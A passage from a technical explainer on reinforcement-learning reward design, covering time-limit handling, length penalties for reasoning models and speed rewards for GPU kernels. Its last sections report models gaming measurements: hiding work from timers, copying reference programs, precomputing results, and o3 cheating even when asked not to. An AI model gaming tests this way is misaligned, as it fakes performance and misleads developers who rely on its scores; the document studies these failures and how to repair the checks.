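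The error works like a lower discount factor, γ(1 − 1/T) for a limit of T steps, so a smaller payoff is enough to make an exit attractive. A designer who blamed the reward might cut the payoff for diving from 80 to 60. That would stop the dives at this limit, but they would return in 100-step episodes, where the learned value of walking is 50.

### A deadline learned as if it did not exist

A task from Pardo and colleagues can illustrate the opposite error. A car waits in a slow queue, nine places from its exit. At each step it can stay in the queue, which moves it forward one place with probability 0.5, or try to overtake, which moves it forward with probability 0.8 but causes a crash with probability 0.1. Reaching the exit gives a reward of 1, and all other rewards are 0. In an earlier version of the paper, presented at a 2017 workshop, Pardo and colleagues set the time limit at 15 steps.

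If the car had unlimited time, it should never overtake, since a patient car always arrives in the end. This remains the best policy with γ = 0.99. An algorithm that bootstraps through the deadline would learn exactly that policy, and the car would reach the exit in time on only 30% of its trips. Always overtaking would raise the figure to 35%. The best policy for a car that knows the remaining time starts out patiently and overtakes only when it falls behind, and it succeeds on 60% of trips. (These percentages follow from the rules of the task; they are not training results.)

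Treating the deadline as termination isn't enough if the agent's input doesn't include the remaining time. Agents without this input settled on fixed mixtures of waiting and overtaking that differed between training runs. The time-aware agent learned to adapt to both its position and the time left.

The difference between termination and truncation also affects how an agent finishes. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a termination, a car can cross the line so fast that it would crash immediately afterwards. If the algorithm treats the finish as a truncation, the car drives the last lap as though the race would continue, which is safer but slower.

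### Results on simulated robots

Pardo and colleagues tested both repairs on PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used learning algorithm. On 19 simulated control tasks, most with a limit of 1,000 steps, they added the remaining time to the agent's input and scored the agent only within the limit. Performance improved on several tasks, most clearly without discounting, where standard PPO often became unstable.

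Pardo and colleagues trained agents on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with a limit of 300 steps. The time-aware agent learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which they call a "photo finish". This is correct if only the first 300 steps count, although the robot would fall if the simulation continued. Without discounting, the standard agent instead learned to stay in place and collect the bonus for remaining upright.

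To test bootstrapping through the time limit, Pardo and colleagues trained agents on short episodes and then let them run for much longer. Hopper agents trained on 200-step episodes were tested for up to a million steps. The best run with standard PPO lasted 7,238 steps. With bootstrapping, agents reached the full million steps, over two hours of hopping, seven times. In another task, which had no natural ending, a ball pushed a cube to one target after another. Agents trained on 50-step episodes reached at most 21 targets in 1,000 steps with standard PPO and at most 36 with bootstrapping.

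These figures are the best results, not averages, and at least 33 of the 40 training runs with bootstrapping never produced a Hopper agent that lasted a million steps. But the averages in the paper's plots are also better with bootstrapping on both tasks.

The evidence on long time limits is mixed. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 agents to compare over 50 design choices. They found that the handling of time limits made no apparent difference on five robot tasks. They attribute this to the 1,000-step limit and advise that large limits need no special treatment. The walking example supports their explanation, since a limit of 1,000 steps lowers the learned value from 100 to only 91, while a limit of 50 lowers it to 34.

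In contrast, *Learning to Locomote*, also from 2020, reports significant improvements from bootstrapping at time limits, especially for the simulated robots Ant and HalfCheetah. Andrychowicz and colleagues tested robots of the same names, also with a limit of 1,000 steps, so the length of the limit probably doesn't explain the disagreement, but the type of algorithm might. Andrychowicz and colleagues studied algorithms that learn from recent experience and then discard it, whereas the target in *Learning to Locomote* uses estimates of the value of each action, which is typical of algorithms that store and reuse old experience.

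Pardo and colleagues argue that reusing old experience would make the error worse. As an agent improves, it reaches the time limit at different rates and in different places, so old records of apparent endings become misleading. In a gridworld with a 200-step limit, standard learning deteriorated quickly as they enlarged the store of old experience. When the algorithm bootstrapped through the limit, the size of the store made almost no difference.

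### How Gymnasium came to report two kinds of ending

Gym, OpenAI's library of training environments, returned a single flag called `done` at each step, which was true whenever the environment needed a reset. A separate entry recorded whether a time limit was the cause, but many programmers did not know about it. They multiplied the value of the next state by (1 − `done`), which set that value to zero at every ending, including those caused by time limits.

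Farama Foundation's *v0.25.0 Release notes* state that most implementations of deep reinforcement learning were incorrect for this reason. The notes do not explain how Farama arrived at "most", but Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* describes a small check from July 2022. Of the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" (DQN is an early deep learning algorithm for games), only the tutorial for TensorFlow Agents, a Google library, handled time limits correctly. The library avoided the problem by returning a discount factor at each step instead of `done`.

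Version 0.26 of Gym replaced `done` with two flags, `terminated` and `truncated`, and its successor Gymnasium kept them. Farama decided against hiding the extra information inside the old flag because faulty programs would have kept running and their developers would never have noticed the mistake. It also rejected Google's solution, partly for the same reason and partly because the discount factor belongs to the learning method, not the environment.

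The correct target is now

r + γ × (1 − `terminated`) × V(s′)

The formula uses `terminated` and ignores `truncated` because both can be true at once. According to the Farama Foundation's *v21 to v26 Migration Guide*, `truncated` is true whenever the agent reaches the limit, even if it also reaches a terminal state on that step. If a robot falls on the last allowed step, the algorithm should not add V(s′), because the fall is a terminal state.

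Gymnasium has separate flags for termination and truncation, but the designer still has to decide which one fits a task's time limit. Gymnasium's standard time limit always reports truncation. For a task with a real deadline, the designer has to report termination instead and include the remaining time in the observation. Gymnasium has a tool that adds the time to the observation, but it doesn't change the truncation to a termination.

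### Errors that remain

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows the correct rule, bootstrapping at time limits but not at true endings, and describes it as standard practice for algorithms that reuse old experience. But correct flags do not guarantee a correct target, because the algorithm also needs the right next state.

Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, found this problem in software that simulates thousands of robots in parallel. When an episode reaches its time limit, the simulator immediately resets the robot and returns the first observation of the new episode. An algorithm that bootstraps from that observation uses the value of the robot's starting position instead of the value of the state it had reached. Sabatini, Li and Hutter changed the software to keep the observation from just before the reset.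 They store the observation instead of its estimated value because the estimate would go out of date as training continued.

With correct handling of time limits and other changes, SAC (soft actor-critic), an algorithm that reuses old experience, matched PPO on seven legged robots under reward functions designed for PPO. The other changes included how the robots explore and how many steps of reward each target includes, so the results do not show how much the handling of time limits contributed.

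A program can also stop recording mid-episode because it has collected enough data for one update. *rl-triton* (2026), a library that speeds up these calculations on graphics processors, therefore treats the end of the recorded data as a separate case from termination and truncation. At a truncation, it requires the program to supply the value of the state that would have come next, because the next stored value belongs to a new episode.

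The older mistake persists in teaching material too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns against bootstrapping past a true ending because doing so makes the algorithm learn rewards that don't exist. Its sample code takes a single `done` flag and tests that the target equals the immediate reward wherever the flag is true. If a reader also sets the flag at time limits, the test will pass even though the target is wrong.

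Time limits can also differ between implementations without anyone intending it. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao et al., 2025) compared five versions of PPO on 56 Atari games. The three best versions differed significantly on nine games. One of the three used Gym, which allowed longer episodes by default than Gymnasium's 108,000 frames. Giving all three the same limit removed the significant differences on three of the nine games. On Atlantis, the Gym version's average score fell from about 2.1 million to 850,000. Some of that drop may be unrelated to learning, since a longer game gives a player more time to score.

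Algorithms can also mistake events other than time limits for real endings. *ReBound* (2026) points out that if a driving simulation treats collisions as terminations, the algorithm estimates the return only up to the first collision. If the car is supposed to recover and drive on, the estimate leaves out everything that follows, including the time lost in recovering.

Bootstrapping is also only as good as the value estimate. One alternative is to let episodes run past their nominal limit until the missing rewards no longer matter, as *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes. If no reward exceeds r_max in size, the rewards missing after n extra steps amount to at most

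r_max × γ^n/(1 − γ)

With r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, keeping the error below 1 point takes 459 extra steps. This lengthens a 1,000-step episode by 46%, but makes a 50-step episode about ten times as long. The error from treating a time limit as a real ending is also largest in short episodes.

A poor value estimate can make a failed run look promising. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) evaluates robot policies from recorded runs, some of which timed out before the robot had finished. Its method carries over value from successful runs that passed through the same states, so it does not treat a robot that needed more time as a failure. Of the methods compared, it was the best at recognising success and the worst at recognising failure.

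## Language models rewarded for short answers or fast code

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers often train models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics. Each token is a step, giving the final answer is the exit, and the exit payoff is 1 for a correct answer. Long answers are expensive to generate, so many developers add a length penalty, which is a step cost. If the penalty is too high, the model earns more reward by guessing than by working the problem out.

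Some developers also reward models for writing programs that run fast, and models have learned to lower the measured run time without making the programs faster.

### The price of a token

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and more tokens usually make a correct answer more likely. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and each token costs 0.0002. A model that answers now has a 0.5 chance of being right, and 3,000 further tokens would raise this to 0.9. The extra reasoning adds 0.4 to the expected reward and costs 0.6, so the model does better to answer now. Continuing pays only if

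rise in the chance of a correct answer > penalty per token × further tokens

This is the same calculation as in the two-exit example, but with a difference in probability instead of payoffs. At a penalty of 0.0002 per token, every 100 tokens must raise the chance of success by 2 percentage points to offset the penalty. The 3,000 tokens would be worth writing only if the penalty were below 0.4/3,000, or about 0.00013 per token.

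With this penalty per token, 5,000 tokens cancel the whole reward for a correct answer. A model that is certain to solve a problem in 6,000 tokens receives −0.2, while a model that guesses immediately, with a one-in-a-hundred chance of being right, averages about 0.01. Responses this long are not unusual; Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) note in *L1* that some models write tens of thousands of tokens for one problem.

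### Penalties on all answers, on correct answers, and budgets

The simplest design subtracts the penalty from every answer. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) writes it as

reward − β × length

where β is the penalty per token. Other designs penalise only correct answers. In the version that *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) analyses, a correct answer earns 1 − β × length and a wrong one earns 0. A developer can also set a budget, with no charge for tokens within it and no reward for an answer that exceeds it.

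The designs differ most on hard problems. Suppose a 1,000-token answer to a moderately difficult problem is right 50% of the time and a 4,000-token answer 90% of the time. On a hard problem, the short answer is right 5% of the time and the long one 30%. With β = 0.0002, the expected rewards are as follows:

| Design | Moderate, short | Moderate, long | Hard, short | Hard, long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
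| Penalty on all answers | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.15 | −0.50 |
| Penalty on correct answers only | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Budget of 4,000 tokens | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Budget of 3,000 tokens | 0.50 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

If the penalty applies to all answers, the model should write the short answer to both problems. If it applies only to correct answers, the long attempt at the hard problem becomes worthwhile, because it will probably fail and failed attempts aren't penalized. The model should still write the short answer to the moderate problem.

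When wrong answers carry no length penalty, a model that cannot solve a problem has no reason to stop writing. A correct answer longer than 5,000 tokens also earns less than 0, so the model would get a higher reward for a wrong answer. *Think Dense, Not Long* notes that developers keep β small so that length doesn't dominate the reward. Even so, it reports that simply adding a length penalty to the correctness reward often lowers accuracy, partly because the same penalty applies to easy and hard problems.

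*Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* argues that a penalty on total length falls equally on useful reasoning and on padding. In principle, a useful token offsets its penalty by making a correct answer more likely, but the training algorithm receives only the total reward for the answer, which makes it hard to determine which tokens helped. The paper proposes waiting until the answer has grown too long before penalising tokens at which the model's next-token prediction was uncertain.

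### A penalty that depends on the other answers

*Kimi k1.5* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, treats correct and wrong answers differently and has no fixed price per token. For each problem, the training system samples several answers and computes

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest length)/(longest length − shortest length)

A correct answer gets a length reward λ, which runs from 0.5 for the shortest answer to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong answer gets λ if λ is negative and 0 otherwise, so a short wrong answer earns no length reward. The system multiplies the length reward by a weight and adds it to the reward for correctness.

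The penalty per token therefore depends on how much the sampled answers vary in length. An extra 100 tokens reduces the reward by a thirtieth of the weight if the answers range from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, but by the full weight if they range from 1,000 to 1,100.

For any weight below 2, even the longest correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, but the model can still have an incentive to gamble on a short answer. If the short and long answers in the table above are the shortest and longest in their group, the long attempt has the higher expected reward only if the weight is below about 0.53 for the moderate problem and 0.48 for the hard one.

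The Kimi team found in early experiments that the length penalty could slow the first phase of training, so they trained the model without it at first and then applied it at a constant level. Knox and colleagues suggest a similar schedule for crash penalties. The delay may help for the same reason here, since an early penalty would deprive the model of practice at longer answers.

To make a second model that gives short answers, the team added another round of training with the length penalty and a much lower length limit. The long-answer model scored 77.5% on AIME 2024, a difficult competition for American school students, and 96.2% on MATH-500, a set of easier problems. The short-answer model scored 60.8% and 94.6%, a drop of about 17 points on the hard problems and less than 2 on the easier ones, as one would expect if hard problems need longer answers. However, the short-answer model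 also went through other training steps, so the length penalty may not account for the whole difference.

### Budgets that the user sets

Aggarwal and Welleck put the budget in the prompt. They took a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, added an instruction such as to think for 2,000 tokens, and trained it with the reward

(1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |target length − actual length|

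In Aggarwal and Welleck's L1-Exact, each token up to the target length raises the reward by 0.0003, which is a stay incentive, and each token beyond it lowers the reward by the same amount. If the target is 3,600 tokens and the model has solved the problem after 600, stopping there gives a reward of only 0.1, so the model does better to keep writing. Aggarwal and Welleck intended this because they wanted the user to control the length.

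When an answer misses its target length by more than 3,333 tokens, the length penalty exceeds the reward for being correct. Targets ranged from 100 to 4,000 tokens during training. With a target of 100, a correct answer of 3,500 tokens receives a lower reward (−0.02) than a wrong answer of 100 tokens (0).

They then trained a second version, L1-Max, to treat the number as an upper limit. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns

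0.0003 × (budget − actual length) + 0.5

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. A correct answer exactly on budget therefore earns 0.5, and one that is 1,667 tokens under budget earns the full 1. Saving more than that brings no further reward. With a budget of 4,000 tokens, the short answer to the moderate problem has an expected reward of 0.5 and the long one 0.45, so the model still does slightly better to answer early. The long answer becomes the better choice at a budget of about 4,200, a little more than it needs.

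Both versions missed the target length by about 3% on average in mathematics and by 20–40% in subjects outside their training. Aggarwal and Welleck also trained the same base model with a 4,000-token limit and no length reward. L1-Exact scored about 1% lower than this model, and L1-Max matched it. L1-Max often used as little as half the tokens of L1-Exact, which uses the same number on easy and hard problems.

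They also asked both versions for short answers and compared them with a conventional model that writes answers of similar length. The table gives accuracy in percent on four sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | AIME | MATH | AMC | OlympiadBench | Average | Average tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional model | 7.7 | 73.4 | 47.5 | 35.4 | 41.0 | 752 |
| L1-Exact | 9.2 | 70.6 | 49.7 | 35.5 | 41.2 | 758 |
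| L1-Max | 11.9 | 78.3 | 55.9 | 38.5 | 46.2 | 720 |

L1-Max scores 5 points higher than the conventional model while using slightly fewer tokens, whereas L1-Exact matches the conventional model's score. Part of L1-Max's advantage could come from additional training, since it started from L1-Exact and trained for another 120 steps.

A smaller budget still lowers accuracy. Aggarwal and Welleck found that accuracy rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the length, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of points. With a fixed penalty, the developer sets the trade-off between length and accuracy once for all problems, while L1 lets the user request more reasoning for problems that need it. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a larger model trained with the same two rewards, in the same order, on budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

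### Lower penalties for harder problems

*Just Enough Thinking* (2025) criticises fixed token budgets because a user may not know how many tokens a problem needs. It makes the length penalty depend on the problem's difficulty, which it estimates during training from the model's success rate. It reports that this saves many tokens while maintaining accuracy.

If the penalty per token on all answers is 0.0002 times the solve rate (the share of sampled answers that are correct), 3,000 extra tokens add a penalty of 0.3 at a solve rate of 50%. This is less than the gain from raising the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9. At a solve rate of 25%, the added penalty is only 0.15, which is also less than the gain from raising the chance of success on the hard problem from 0.05 to 0.3. The full penalty applies to problems that the model always solves, where extra tokens can't improve the success rate.

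But the model would then face no penalty on problems it never solves, so it could write without limit. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) prevents this by reducing the penalty on hard problems only for correct answers. It uses a fixed factor for wrong answers and always applies the full penalty to answers that reach the length limit. The penalty begins only in a buffer zone just below that limit, so answers of ordinary length are not penalized.

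The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a variant by Su and Cardie that adjusts the length penalty during training according to the model's accuracy. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) adds a length term to the reward of 1 for a correct answer, rather than subtracting one, to keep the rewards for correct and wrong answers further apart. It reports that accuracy collapses once a penalty pushes answers below the length the model needs, and that its own penalty shortened the answers of a 7-billion-parameter model much more than those of a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

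*DLER* (2025), by the chip company NVIDIA, argues that accuracy losses come from poor optimisation during training and don't call for more sophisticated penalties. It uses the simplest penalty, a plain cut-off on length. With several changes to the training algorithm, it cut output by more than 70% and was still more accurate than earlier methods for shortening answers. This is good evidence that the training algorithm affects accuracy, but weaker evidence that a penalty per token would be harmless, because a cut-off doesn't penalise tokens within the limit and so doesn't create the incentive in the first example. A version with a tighter limit for easier questions saves further tokens.

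### How GRPO lengthens wrong answers

Models can also drift towards long answers when the reward has no term for length. One cause is a detail of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm for training reasoning models. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and computes for each answer

advantage = (reward − group mean)/group standard deviation

Training then makes the tokens in an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Every token in an answer has the same advantage, which GRPO divides by the answer's length.

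Suppose half the answers in a group are correct. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so correct answers have an advantage of +1 and wrong answers have an advantage of −1. After the division, the push on each token is as follows.

| Answer | 500 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | +0.002 | +0.0002 |
| Wrong | −0.002 | −0.0002 |

Each token in the long wrong answer receives a tenth of the penalty given to each token in the short one. Training therefore favours short correct answers over long correct ones, but long wrong answers over short wrong ones, even though every wrong answer earns a reward of 0. As with the mishandled time limits, the problem is in the algorithm, not the reward.

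Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, while studying why answers grow longer during training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, wrote longer answers as training went on, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reason. Liu and colleagues argue that part of the growth may come from the division by length.

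To test this, they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using standard GRPO and a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by length or by the standard deviation. Answers grew longer under both algorithms while the reward was rising, but only the GRPO answers kept growing after it levelled off. In tests, wrong answers were much shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was no lower. So some of the growth accompanies better performance, but the growth that continues after the reward levels off appears to be mostly an artefact.

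The same error predates GRPO. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO and found that all five divided by the length of the answer, although PPO's formula does not. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from an earlier stage of training, where it is harmless because all texts have the same length.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) explains the bias the same way and reports that a model trained on both correct and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct answers. This fits the explanation, but leaving out the wrong answers also changes the training in ways unrelated to length.

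Removing the bias does not necessarily improve accuracy. *VL Norm* (2025) compared ways of averaging over tokens on two tasks and two model sizes. The original GRPO division had an average score of 0.680, against 0.662 for Dr. GRPO. The main benefit Liu and colleagues claim is fewer wasted tokens, which these scores do not measure.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also distort a length penalty. Suppose every answer in a group is correct, half of them have 1,000 tokens and half 1,100, and the penalty is 0.0002 per token. The rewards are 0.80 and 0.78, with a standard deviation of 0.01, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as for correct and wrong answers in a group where half the answers are correct. On a question that the model always solves, being 100 tokens shorter therefore counts as much as being correct does elsewhere. A smaller penalty wouldn't change this, because the standard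 deviation would shrink in proportion.

### Answers cut off at the length limit

Training systems limit how long an answer can be, so some answers are cut off before the model has finished. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. By default, it also penalized cut-off answers, even if the reasoning up to that point was sound.

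The limit usually exists for convenience in training, but GRPO keeps no estimate of a state's value, so it cannot bootstrap at the cut-off as the algorithms in the previous section do. *DAPO* first excluded cut-off answers from the training calculation, which raised the score on AIME 2024 from 30 to 36.

The paper also introduced a gradual penalty for long answers. The first 16,384 tokens carry no penalty. Over the next 4,096, the penalty rises linearly from 0 to 1, and the system cuts the answer off at 20,480 tokens.

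| Length in tokens | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 16,384 | 1 | −1 |
| 18,432 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 20,480 | 0 | −2 |

In the last stretch, each token lowers the reward by about 0.00024, more than in the first example. But a wrong answer earns −1 instead of 0, so raising the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 0.8 to the expected reward, while 3,000 tokens subtract 0.73, which makes the longer attempt just worthwhile. A correct answer at the limit also scores higher than a quick wrong one.

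With this penalty, the AIME score rose from 38 to 41, after an intervening change had raised it from 36 to 38. The team also divided by the total number of tokens in the group, rather than by the length of each answer as GRPO does, so that every token counts equally. This added only 1 point, but they found that training became more stable and length increased in a healthier way. These scores do not isolate the effect of each change, because the team made them one after another.

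Leaving out cut-off answers lets a model that is heading for a wrong answer avoid the penalty by writing past the limit. *VL Norm* later tested both this treatment and the gradual penalty on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and found that neither helped. Leaving out cut-off answers led to the longest answers, probably because running past the limit was no longer penalized. The gradual penalty led to the shortest, which limited how much the model explored.

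*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) scores an overlong answer at −1, below a wrong answer at 0. This strongly encourages the model to finish within the limit, but it also encourages guessing. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, and a serious attempt has a 40% chance of being correct, a 40% chance of running into the limit and a 20% chance of being wrong. The attempt's expected reward is 0, while a short guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.05.

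*Kimi k1.5* avoids cutting off some long answers. If an answer exceeds the token limit for one round of training, the system saves the unfinished text and the model continues it in the next round. The system also detects repeated passages, stops them early and can penalise them, so the model cannot fill the extra rounds with repetition.

### Speed as a reward in training

A reward for fast code usually depends on how much faster a program runs than a reference program, provided its output is correct. Many experiments use GPU kernels, small programs that carry out one operation on a graphics processor, because faster kernels make AI systems cheaper to run and their speed seems easy to measure. But a program that does nothing is the fastest, so the reward works only if the timer covers all the work and the correctness check detects skipped work.

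*CUDA-L1* (2025) trained a model to speed up kernels, which are programs that run on a graphics processor. A graphics processor can work through several queues of tasks at once, but the timer covered only the main queue. The model learned to write programs that moved work to other queues, so the timer stopped before the work was finished. Of 250 generated programs, 82 (32.8%) did this, and the apparent overall speedup was 18-fold. The fix was to wait for all queues to finish before stopping the timer. The model also learned to shrink the task by lowering settings that determined the amount of work.

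*Kevin* (2025) describes a model that exploited the correctness check. It was supposed to write its own kernel, but sometimes it copied the reference program, which earned the reward for a correct answer at normal speed. It also wrote kernels that did not work and added an instruction to run the reference program if they failed. The developers then gave a reward of 0 to any program that contained certain commands needed for these tricks. This rule is simple to apply, but it also rejects legitimate programs that use the same commands, and it blocks only tricks the developers already know about.

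*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six kinds of faked work that appeared in training. Some programs called the existing operation and wrote no kernel. Others included a kernel that only copied the result, that the program never ran, or whose output the program ignored. Checking that a program contains a new kernel would catch only the first kind, and checking that the kernel runs would miss the copying.

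### Speed tests of finished models

Models can also cheat in tests, where they receive no reward for their scores. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, documented this in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), mainly for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. METR infers that the model learned to cheat in training and does the same on similar tasks.

METR asked o3 to make a kernel faster, and in 6 of 24 runs the model interfered with the timer or copied the answer that the scoring program had already computed. Another task was to shorten the running time of a script that fine-tunes a language model. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results* calls this the most hackable task. In all 21 runs, o3 computed the result in advance and stored it, so the script appeared to be very fast.

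Reward hacking was much less common in HCAST, a broader set of tasks, than in RE-Bench, the research benchmark that includes these two. METR counted 8 cases in 1,087 HCAST runs and 39 in 128 RE-Bench runs. One possible reason is that the model could see the whole scoring program in RE-Bench, though the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder. The counts are for an earlier version of o3, and METR warns that it may have missed cases.

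Instructions did little to stop o3 from planning to cheat in the script task. It planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when METR added a request not to cheat, and 95% with a request to use only methods that the designer had probably intended. Each prompt had 20 runs, so the difference between 80% and 95% is three runs and may be chance.

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for GPU kernels, has a larger sample. It rejected 589 submissions by AI agents, or 14.5% of the total.

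| Behaviour | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calculating with lower precision than the task required | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replacing the functions that measure time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Moving work to queues that the timer did not cover | 100 | 2.5% |
| Storing correct results and reusing them during timing | 67 | 1.6% |

The remaining 29 rejected submissions used rarer methods. Lower precision differs from the other violations because the program really runs faster and only its accuracy suffers. The other three rows, about 7% of submissions, concern false times.

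Models behave similarly in tests with realistic software. *Hungry Hungry Reward Hackers and How We Catch Them* describes a growing number of cases on GSO, a benchmark in which models must speed up existing code. It emphasises that models started exploiting the evaluation even when tasks were difficult but not impossible.

### Repairing the measurement

Developers can respond by penalising programs that cheat or by making cheating ineffective. Suppose the reward equals the measured speedup, an honest program runs twice as fast as the reference, and a faked one appears to run 20 times as fast. If a detector sets the reward to 0 whenever it catches a fake, cheating has the higher expected reward unless the detector catches more than 90% of fakes. Capping the rewarded speedup at 4 would lower the required detection rate to 50%, but the model would then gain nothing from honest improvements beyond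 the cap.

METR warns that a model penalised by a monitor may learn to get around it, as Pan and colleagues warn about their detectors. METR suggests using the monitor to find the flaw in the scoring program and then fixing it. The change in *CUDA-L1* is a fix of this kind, since moving work to another queue no longer lowers the measured time. *SOL-ExecBench* combines checks while the program runs with code review by a language model.

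Repairs of this kind have to continue as models improve. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reports broad agreement that tests which are harder to exploit reduce reward hacking, but that more capable models find more ways around them. Findings are mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often. Rogero also cites an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive AI, in which o3 favoured the grading program over human instructions more as training progressed. This supports METR's inference that the behaviour in tests comes from training.
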